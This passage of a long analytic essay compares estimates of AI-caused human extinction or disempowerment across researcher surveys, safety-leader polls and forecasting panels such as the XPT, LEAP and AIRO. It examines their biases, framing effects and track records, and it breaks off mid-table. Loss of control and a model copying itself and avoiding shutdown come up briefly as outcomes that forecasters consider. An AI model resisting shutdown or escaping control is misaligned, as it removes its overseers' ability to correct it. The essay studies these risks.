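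Her stronger argument is that most people couldn't have known the survey asked about risk when they decided whether to take it. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Anyone who opened the survey could look at three pages before having to answer, and only the third mentioned extinction. About 15 percent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95 percent reached the end. If the subject put off unworried researchers, many more of them should have quit when they reached it.

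Respondents strongly concerned about AI risk can't account for the median either. Only 10.3 percent of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was a particular interest of theirs. Even if all of them answered above the median, removing them would move the median to what is now about the 45th percentile, which is still 5 percent. AI Impacts also found a median of 5 percent among respondents who had thought about the subject only a little or very little. In another question, 55 percent of those asked attributed people's concerns about AI risk largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, a result that would be unlikely if alarmed researchers dominated the sample.

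These replies are better evidence against a large bias than a small one, and even a small one would matter. When Grace and colleagues asked about the long-run effects of advanced AI, 57.8 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. The true figure would be 50 percent if those people were just 1.37 times (0.578/0.422) as likely to answer as the rest, for example if their response rate was 17.4 percent and everyone else's was 12.7 percent. Response rates do differ this much between groups. Women, for instance, answered at about two thirds of the overall rate, though they were only about a tenth of the people invited.

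At least one known bias lowers the result. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84 percent as likely to respond as the average researcher, and those who did gave higher risk estimates. The researchers' true median in 2023 could have been a few points above or below 5 percent, but the survey's methods make it unlikely that a small group of activists produced the 5 percent figure.

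### Four versions of the extinction question

AI Impacts randomly assigned people one of three versions of a question about extinction. Nearly everyone also answered a fourth question, in which AI Impacts told them to assume that there will eventually be *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
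|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run impact of HLMI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

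Each of the first three groups is a random part of the sample, and together they add up to 2,637 people, or 95 percent of it. Some critics were therefore wrong to conclude from the smaller numbers in the second column that most respondents had skipped the subject.

Random assignment also lets us check whether the answers are consistent, and in one case they aren't. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could destroy or disempower humanity, since someone could also use a perfectly obedient system to do it. The probability of this outcome through loss of control therefore can't be higher than its probability from all causes. Yet the median estimate for loss of control is twice as high, and the mean is 3.2 points higher. The standard error of that difference in means is about 1.2 points, so chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain it. Naming a cause probably makes the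 outcome easier to imagine.

This is a *framing effect*, a change in answers caused by a question's wording or response format. Interviewers and speakers usually discuss loss of control, so a forecaster who compares an AI leader's estimate of that risk with ESPAI should use the 10 percent median.

Adding a deadline to the question had little effect. The median stayed at 5 percent, and the mean fell by 1.8 points, which could be chance. Researchers may think nearly all the risk falls within the next century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline, and we can't tell which from their answers. The version with a deadline is still more useful because it can be compared with other dated forecasts. AI Impacts did not ask about 2050. If the yearly risk were constant, 5 percent over 100 years would become about 1.2 percent over 24 years, but that assumption makes little sense for people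 who expect the most powerful systems to arrive around the middle of the century.

The largest difference is between the first three questions, whose means average 16.6 percent, and the fourth, at 9.0 percent. Mostly the same people answered all four. The fourth question assumed that HLMI will exist, which should, if anything, have raised its figure. But it also asked respondents to divide 100 percent among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, while the others asked for a single number. Having to leave room for good outcomes may have led people who would otherwise have answered 30 or 50 to give a lower number. The single-number questions also came at the end of the survey, when respondents had been thinking about AI's effects for some time.

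The difference is mostly in the high answers. On the fourth question, one respondent in ten gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 25 percent or more. On the loss-of-control question, the middle half of the answers spanned 29 percentage points. Since no answer can be below zero, at least a quarter of respondents must have said 29 percent or more.

A change of format can nearly halve the mean, which some forecasters may prefer because it gives more weight to worried researchers. The median is steadier, at 5 percent in three versions and 10 percent in the other. But even on the first question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 points, so at least a quarter of researchers gave 19 percent or more.

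### What respondents mean by 5 percent

Critics also suspect that some respondents write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely". People tend to enter round numbers in a blank percentage box, and someone who thinks the risk is one in a million would have to type 0.0001.

Grace and colleagues cite the most worrying evidence for this themselves. In a 2023 study, Ezra Karger and others asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways. Graduates who saw example odds of rare events gave estimates almost a million times lower than those who didn't. An effect of that size would turn an estimate of 5 percent into about one in 20 million.

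They reply that AI researchers know more about the subject and are used to working with numbers, which might make them less sensitive to examples. They also note that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, so further information seems unlikely to lower the numbers sharply. The second point is weak because people who are worried about AI have more reason to think about it, and the correlation doesn't show what would happen if unworried people thought harder. Example odds also differ from further reflection about AI, since they give people a scale on which 1 percent no longer looks like the smallest possible answer.

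Confusion about small numbers can't easily explain the high answers. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the version of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extinction-level outcome, and someone who means "practically never" would not write 20 percent. Correcting the confusion could therefore lower the median, but a worried minority would remain. A survey could measure the drop by showing the example odds to a random half of the AI researchers.

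### Years against probabilities, and tasks against occupations

ESPAI's questions about timing show even larger framing effects. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the years by which a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. It asked the other half how likely the milestone was to be feasible by each of several given years. For HLMI, the first group put the 50 percent date 17 years away, around 2040, while the second put it 34 years away, around 2057. Nobody knows which format gives more accurate answers, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally and reported 2047.

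To produce a combined timeline forecast, the surveyors had to turn each respondent's three answers into a full curve and then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgment calls. The extinction results avoid this problem because each respondent gave a single probability.

The surveys also have the problem of format. Every extinction question in the 2023 survey asks for a probability, as LEAP's questions about catastrophe do. For high-level machine intelligence, that format produced later dates than asking for a year did. If the same is true of extinction, asking researchers for the year by which the risk reaches 5 percent would produce earlier dates, implying more risk by 2050. This is a guess by analogy, but AI Impacts could easily test it in the next edition.

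The other, stranger effect came from asking about tasks or occupations. AI Impacts asked some people about HLMI, which requires machines to beat human workers at every *task*, and others about full automation of labor, which requires machines that could beat them at every *occupation*. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do all the tasks should be able, or nearly able, to do the jobs. Yet the combined forecast gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation only by 2116, a gap of 69 years. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than 60 years.

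*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions this gap but describes HLMI as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person. Under that definition, a wait of several decades before machines could do *all* jobs would be unremarkable. The result is so odd because ESPAI's actual definition is much stronger.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they list some differences between the questions that may have contributed. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before estimating full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. People who picture a robot surgeon may think of obstacles that they wouldn't think of when reading the phrase "every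 task". Some respondents may also have pictured companies adopting the machines, although the instructions were to think only about feasibility.

A risk estimate with a deadline depends partly on when the respondent expects advanced AI to arrive. Someone who expects machines to surpass people in the 2040s has most of a century left in which something could go wrong, while someone who expects it after 2116 has a few years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks can move the same population from the first view to the second, so the 5 percent estimate for the next 100 years may depend on which picture of advanced AI respondents had in mind. Grace and her co-authors conclude from effects of this kind that even the combined answer to a particular question is not an accurate guide to the truth. They still think that familiarity with the technology puts AI researchers among the people best placed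 to guess.

### How quickly the answers go out of date

ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The expected date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, but estimates of extinction risk hardly changed. The median answer to the general question stayed at 5 percent, and the mean rose from 15.7 to 16.2 percent. For the question about loss of control, the median stayed at 10 percent and the mean fell from 20.5 to 19.4 percent.

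Researchers' timelines moved in a year when AI advanced unusually fast, but their concern about the risk either stayed level or softened, depending on the question. On the question about HLMI's long-run impact, the mean probability given to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of people who gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent. The larger pool of invitations in 2023 probably doesn't explain these drops, since researchers from the two original conferences answered much like everyone else.

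Those answers date from October 2023. AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 and published the results, which include the latest ESPAI figures for extinction, in September 2026. But those results are already old too. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics around 2054. OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Researchers who have seen that might now give much higher or lower estimates of risk. Christiano's and Hubinger's figures are more recent, which may explain part of any gap between them and ESPAI's.

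### Safety leaders, a Delphi panel and a Harvard audience

In February 2026, a survey of 59 leaders in AI safety found a median estimate of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The ESPAI question with a 100-year deadline is reasonably comparable, because the outcome is nearly the same and the deadline is only about 23 years later. The safety leaders' median is five times the ESPAI median, and their mean is more than twice the ESPAI mean.

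Part of the gap must come from who goes into the field. Some of it could also come from knowledge, since safety leaders have spent years on arguments that many ESPAI respondents had barely considered, and ESPAI respondents who had thought more about the subject tended to give higher estimates. The survey also came more than two years later. The medians alone can't separate these causes, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that the safety leaders are right because they are specialists or wrong because they are self-selected.

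The survey shows that Amodei's 25 percent is ordinary among people who lead work on AI safety, so a forecaster who has already taken that group's opinion into account learns little more from his. The survey's result can't be compared directly with LEAP's 5 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2100, because LEAP's definition requires a tenth of humanity to die, and humanity could permanently lose its power without that happening.

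The 272 experts in the 2026 Delphi study used a more careful procedure than either survey, but they estimated something much milder. That study counts an event as "catastrophic" if it kills a million people, about one eight-hundredth of the toll that LEAP's question requires, or causes $100 billion in losses. The experts' estimates of more than 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks are therefore no evidence that they would give extinction 10 percent. The nearest comparison is LEAP's 62 percent for the event with the same financial threshold, though the Delphi estimates covered a period 20 years shorter and LEAP's threshold for deaths was far lower, at 50.

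The probabilities of the 18 risks also can't be added together to get the chance that at least one will happen. Suppose each risk had exactly a 10 percent chance. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85 percent. If a single cause, such as very fast progress in AI, would set off all of them or none, it would be 10 percent. The real figure depends on how closely the risks are linked, which can't be determined from separate estimates for each risk. A forecaster can still use the study to compare one kind of risk with another under the same threshold.

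*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the Harvard audience's mean answer as 50.5 percent, against 16.2 percent for the AI researchers. Besides the choice of audience, the wording may have contributed to the difference. The organisers added a qualifier containing the word "unimpeded" to ESPAI's question. A reader could take that to mean AI progress that nobody slows down or regulates, which would make the answer a conditional estimate, like Christiano's coin flip. ESPAI's respondents could allow for governments stepping in.

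Because audience members chose from ranges, their true median could have been 41 percent or 59 percent. If the lowest range was equally wide, the organisers could not have distinguished someone who thought the risk was 1 percent from someone who thought it was 15 percent, and most AI researchers gave answers in that region. The audience's number deserves almost no weight as an estimate of the risk. It is more useful as a baseline for the audience's answers to the same question after the event, when the discussion was the main thing that had changed.

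## Judging the forecasting panels

A forecasting panel supplies some of what a survey of AI researchers lacks. The organisers put a date on each question, ask for written reasons, and recruit both specialists and people with good records in earlier tournaments. The main panels on AI catastrophe all come from the Forecasting Research Institute. It has kept nearly the same definition of a catastrophe since 2022, which makes its results easy to compare, but any weakness in how it writes questions could affect all of them.

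### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields that bear on humanity's survival. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But the same write-up lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so the two totals are probably swapped.

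Participants worked through four stages, refining their forecasts and written explanations with the help of a team. The institute offered money for accuracy and prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. This took far more effort than answering a survey. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalls spending about 90 minutes on a first answer to one question about a pandemic.

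| Median forecast | Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of catastrophe by 2100 is 5.6 times the superforecasters', and for extinction it is about eight times. The ratios are much larger for 2030, though few people have a good sense of the difference between one in a million and one in 5,000.

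Both groups thought extinction much less likely than catastrophe, and some of the teams' arguments explain why. Forecasters pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to go to the great effort of killing them. That makes extinction less likely, but not the death of a tenth of humanity. Other sceptical arguments apply to both events, for instance that AI progress may stall without new breakthroughs, or that people will defend themselves.

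These figures are easy to mix up. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, recalls the median forecasts for extinction caused by AI as 6 percent among AI experts and 1 percent among superforecasters, but those are the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause.

The experts' 12 percent falls within the range that AI leaders give in public, but it comes from only 30 people, and they are an unusual group. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that worries a lot about AI, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Experts also dropped out far more often, at 51 percent compared with 19 percent. One reader of the announcement suspects that experts who agree to spend months debating the end of the world with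 strangers are unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that the world might end. Nobody has tested this, but it would raise the experts' median.

Few people changed their minds during the tournament, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because they wouldn't face the embarrassment of being proved wrong about 2100. They point out that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. A simpler explanation that also fits is that these people expect the danger to come later.

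Several participants blamed the format. They debated in comment threads with about a dozen teammates, most of whom they knew only by username, and a reply could take more than a week. If the format was the problem, a smaller group with more time and live conversation should have done better.

### Paying people to predict one another

Organisers can't pay anyone for being right about 2100, so the XPT used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. In its version, each participant gave a forecast and also predicted the forecasts of the other superforecasters and experts. The score depended on how accurate those predictions were, so participants had no direct reason to state their own probability honestly.

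People with high scores gave lower risk estimates, in both groups.

| Median forecast by 2100 | All superforecasters | Top-scoring fifth | All AI experts | Top-scoring fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

If reciprocal scores predict accuracy on distant questions, the experts' 12 percent estimate should be lowered to about 3 percent. Hadshar cites evidence that the scores correlate with accuracy over short periods, but nobody knows whether the correlation holds for forecasts to 2100. The top fifth of the AI experts was also only five people.

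The scores could favour low estimates for a reason unrelated to accuracy. People tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose the true medians are 2 percent for superforecasters and 12 percent for experts, and that everyone guesses halfway between their own view and the true median for each group. Someone who believes 20 percent guesses 11 and 16, and is off by 13 points in total. Someone who believes 3 percent guesses 2.5 and 7.5, and is off by 5. The second person scores better, though we have assumed nothing about which of them knows more about AI.

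Karger and colleagues found that people in the tournament who were strongly worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about the long run. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters did better overall only because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a fairly small circle of people who have discussed forecasts with one another for years. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. It would be rash to cut the experts' figure to a quarter based on these scores.

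### Eight weeks of argument between two camps

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people it chose because they disagreed. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI specialists. The 11 worried participants were all specialists, found through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

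The forecasters estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was narrow, covering only human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Permanent rule by machines would not have counted if people remained numerous and productive.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, writing and talking on video calls for the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. That fall was partly a response to the news, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates cited the attention that politicians and the public had begun giving AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

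Each side could summarise the other's arguments well by the end, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap well. Karger told Rodriguez that he sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement.

The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might reduce their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap by about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

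This is small partly because of arithmetic. A person's estimate today has to equal the average of what they would believe after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone at 25 percent who sees a one-in-five chance of a development that would bring them down to 6.2 percent. If it doesn't happen, that person must go up to 29.7 percent:

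0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25

If both sides agree on how likely the development is, the average gap between them can't shrink as long as the worried side remains the more worried one, because each side's average estimate afterwards equals its estimate today. A question narrows the gap on average only if the two sides also disagree about its answer. They did disagree about METR's finding. The sceptics gave it a chance of about 1 percent, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent. So the 5 percent figure means that they didn't expect to see such evidence by 2030, not that evidence could never move them.

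Much of the dispute was about timing. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the worried group 88 percent, that AI would exceed people at more than 95 percent of economically important mental work by 2100. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were also similar: the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, to a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population and very low human wellbeing. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

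The two groups reached their dates from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Neither starting point is a probability that someone can look up, which helps explain why many hours of discussion changed little.

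### LEAP's forecasts in 2026

LEAP began in June 2025 and draws on a much broader group. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, plus 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Only 20 of the 339 experts worked for one of five leading AI companies. Not everyone answers each time, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts.

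The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, is the most useful human benchmark for AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for an overall forecast and for one under each of two assumptions about AI progress by 2030. Slow progress means that AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while rapid progress means that it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

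| LEAP experts' median for AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says rapid progress increases risk fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

The scenarios make it easier to compare the panel's forecasts with AI leaders' estimates, because the leaders mostly expect rapid progress. Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. A LEAP expert who came to agree with him about the pace, but changed no other view, would give an estimate closer to 10 percent than 5 for the rest of the century. Some of the gap between leaders and panels therefore comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, and new evidence about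 that arrives every month. The ninth wave closed three months before OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem, so experts in a new wave might well give the rapid scenario more weight.

The panel's figures also reflect possible government responses. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity, and the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A leader estimating the risk if nobody intervenes could agree with these forecasters and still give a much higher number.

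Superforecasters gave a median probability of 70 percent that AI would cause an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, higher than the experts' 62 percent. Their low estimates in the XPT therefore seem to reflect doubts about very large disasters rather than about all harm from AI.

A LEAP median, like an ESPAI median, can hide wide disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that differences between experts made up about half of the variation in the forecasts from the first waves, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest. When asked whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of the LEAP experts gave a probability of 81 percent or more and another quarter gave 30 percent or less.

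### AIRO's ensemble of AI forecasters

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute added a panel made up entirely of AI models. Every week, its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) takes the median of the probabilities given by four leading models. Each model runs its own web searches, reads what it finds and submits a forecast with a short explanation.

AIRO's first median forecasts for AI catastrophe were 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 medians were two to three times LEAP's. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent (Opus 5), which was below the LEAP experts' median, to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra).

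The case for listening to AIRO rests on results from ordinary forecasting questions. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill. That is good evidence that such models can find relevant news, judge how often similar events have happened and combine the two into a sensible probability. But ForecastBench can score only questions that have already resolved, so it has not tested forecasts about an AI catastrophe in 2050.

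In the institute's own results, the XPT's superforecasters estimated a 2.13 percent chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, while AI models with about the same skill on ordinary questions produced an estimate of 12.3 percent. The two forecasts were made four years apart, and AI progress in that time may account for some of the difference. But because the two groups are about equally accurate on ordinary questions, we can't use that accuracy to judge which estimate is closer to the truth.

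AIRO's four forecasting models are also not fully independent. Two came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all four can access LEAP's medians and Amodei's remarks online. The institute calls automated forecasting a supplement to human elicitation, which seems right. AIRO's clearest advantage is speed, since it can respond within a week to events that a human panel might not consider for months.

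### Three questions that went wrong

Even careful organisers can ask a question badly. The largest known effect of how a question is asked is the drop in college graduates' estimates after they saw example odds. In a survey that accompanied the XPT, 912 graduates gave a median of 2 percent for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, which was between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates. In a follow-up, the organisers showed people from the same sample ten probabilities for comparison, such as the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median for AI extinction was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

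The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which change mattered. Giving the same examples as percentages would separate the two effects. The lower answer also isn't clearly better, because while a percentage box may draw people up toward 1 percent, a list that ends with 1 in 10 million may draw them down just as strongly.

The effect was probably weaker in the tournament, since its participants knew more about the risks or about probabilities, but even a much weaker effect would matter. If asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of only 20, their 0.38 percent estimate for extinction would become about 1 in 5,300. Karger told Rodriguez that forecasters don't yet know how to elicit very low probabilities. If percentages inflate small answers, the panels' medians are too high, and the gap between them and the AI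 leaders' estimates is wider than it looks.

LEAP made a different mistake in its first wave. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the question had asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of what had happened. The institute wanted something it could later score, and a vote among panelists gives a definite result. A predicted share of votes is not a probability, however, as two invented experts show. The first thinks rapid progress has a 20 percent chance, and expects 95 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5 percent if it doesn't. The second thinks it has a 5 percent chance, but has less faith in the panel and expects 80 and 20 percent. Both should answer 23:

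0.20 × 95 + 0.80 × 5 = 23

0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 20 = 23

Readers spotted the error in November 2025, and the institute corrected both its paper and *Introducing LEAP*. The correction didn't fix the data, because some panelists had probably answered the simpler question that the institute first described. The ninth wave's catastrophe forecasts don't have this problem, because panelists gave the probability of an event. But combining the slow and rapid forecasts requires a probability of rapid progress, which the 23 percent figure doesn't provide.

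The third case has had less attention. After the XPT, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AI that can cheaply replace human labour) arrives by 2070. Hadshar reports that this assumption more than quadrupled the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100, from 0.225 to 1 percent, and tripled the AI experts' median, from 2 to 6 percent. But the follow-up asked about human extinction without naming AI as the cause. Without the assumption, the main tournament's medians for extinction from all causes were already 1 percent for superforecasters and 6 percent for experts in all fields. The reported increase could therefore come largely from the change of question. LEAP's comparison of slow and rapid progress is more trustworthy because its question is about the same event each time.

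### Who is asked and how they are asked

AI leaders give higher numbers than panels, possibly because they answer loosely and a careful procedure would lower their estimates. They may instead belong to a group of people who think the risk is high however anyone asks them. The institute's studies allow a rough test of these two explanations, because some vary the people and others vary the procedure.

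| What changed | Event | Estimates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: superforecasters or AI experts | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% or 12% | 5.6 |
| People: superforecasters or AI experts | AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% or 3% | 8 |
| People: sceptical or worried camp, after debate | existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% or 20% | 167 |
| Procedure: worried camp before or after debate | existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 25% or 20% | 1.25 |
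| Procedure: college graduates answering in percentages or in odds with examples | AI extinction by 2100 | 2% or 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The ratio is as high as 167 partly because the institute picked people who disagreed strongly. For the same reason, the worried camp's 20 percent doesn't show what AI experts in general believe. It is more useful to compare that camp's answers before and after the debate. Its members had an exact definition, a deadline and capable opponents, and they typically spent 31 hours on the work. Their median was still 20 percent, close to what Amodei and Hinton say in public. If high numbers came mainly from careless speech, the camp's estimates should have fallen much further. AI safety leaders who answered a survey in February 2026 gave a similar median of 25 percent, without any debate.

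The choice of respondents probably explains much of the gap between leaders and panels, and the fact that a leader gave a figure on stage is not enough reason to discount it. But the leaders have not been through such a debate, and some of them might change their estimates more than the worried camp did. The college graduates' answers also show that procedure can matter enormously, at least for people who have thought little about the subject.

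A person's job seems to affect their forecasts less than their outlook does. In LEAP's first waves, 32 of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. The questions were about AI progress, not catastrophe, and few of the industry staff came from the leading companies. Still, the results give little support to the idea that working in the industry is enough to make someone expect faster progress. The XPT's experts, many of them with ties to effective altruism, put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent in 2022, while LEAP's broader panel put it at 5 percent in 2026.

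Even a panel that expected AI to progress as fast as the leaders do would give lower risk estimates than their highest ones. Assuming rapid progress, LEAP's median expert gives a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, so the chance by 2036 can be no higher. Hubinger gives a more than 10 percent chance that every human will be dead by 2036, which is more than twice as high for a far more extreme event.

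## Checking track records and whether they carry over to catastrophe

Nobody can score a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2050 until the catastrophe happens or until about 2050. But the people who make such forecasts have also predicted benchmark scores, company revenues and mathematical proofs, and many of those outcomes are now known. They show who has understood the pace of AI progress. It is harder to establish whether those people are also better judges of the danger.

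### The XPT's first 38 answers

The XPT's organisers asked 172 questions in 2022, and by mid-2025 they knew the answers to 38. Four of these were about AI's performance on tests: MATH (school competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

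| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The experts had given each of the four outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. Multiplying the four ratios, which gives about 65, would overstate the evidence that the experts understood AI better, because all four outcomes depended largely on how fast language models improved. One correct hunch about that would have produced good forecasts for all of them. If we count them as a single observation, the ratio is about 3.

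On climate technology, by contrast, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. In both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did. AI then progressed faster than either group forecast, and green technology progressed more slowly. The AI experts' better result may therefore be partly due to specialists' general enthusiasm for their own subject.

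Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of the participants' forecasts beat individual performance by about one standard deviation, so pooling forecasts helped much more than picking the most accurate group.

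Individual forecasters did not beat two rules that need no expertise: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Even the median forecasts did no better than the trend rule. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. This matters when using such scores to judge a p(doom), because the no-change rule would put the probability of AI catastrophe at zero and score perfectly every year until one happened.

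### Benchmark forecasts before and after the XPT

Other forecasting exercises had similar results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* summarises the results of forecasts of benchmark scores that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters from the company Hypermind both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, and the superforecasters underestimated it most. Steinhardt himself and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were better calibrated. By the second year machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

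People don't underestimate everything about AI, though. An analysis of a Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy published found that forecasters were too low on benchmarks but too high on computing power, on counts of publications and, to a lesser extent, on economic measures. The first ESPAI, in 2016, also did well for a while. When Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked its milestones in 2023, the 352 experts had expected six of them too early and six too late. Only one result fell outside their 90 percent intervals. (It was the video game Angry Birds, at which AI had still not beaten people.)

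LEAP's forecasts are the most useful update because the panel is recent and broad. The table shows three for which we can already compare the median expert forecast with what happened. FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. METR's 80 percent time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert.

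| Measure | Panel answered in | Median expert's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2025 | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
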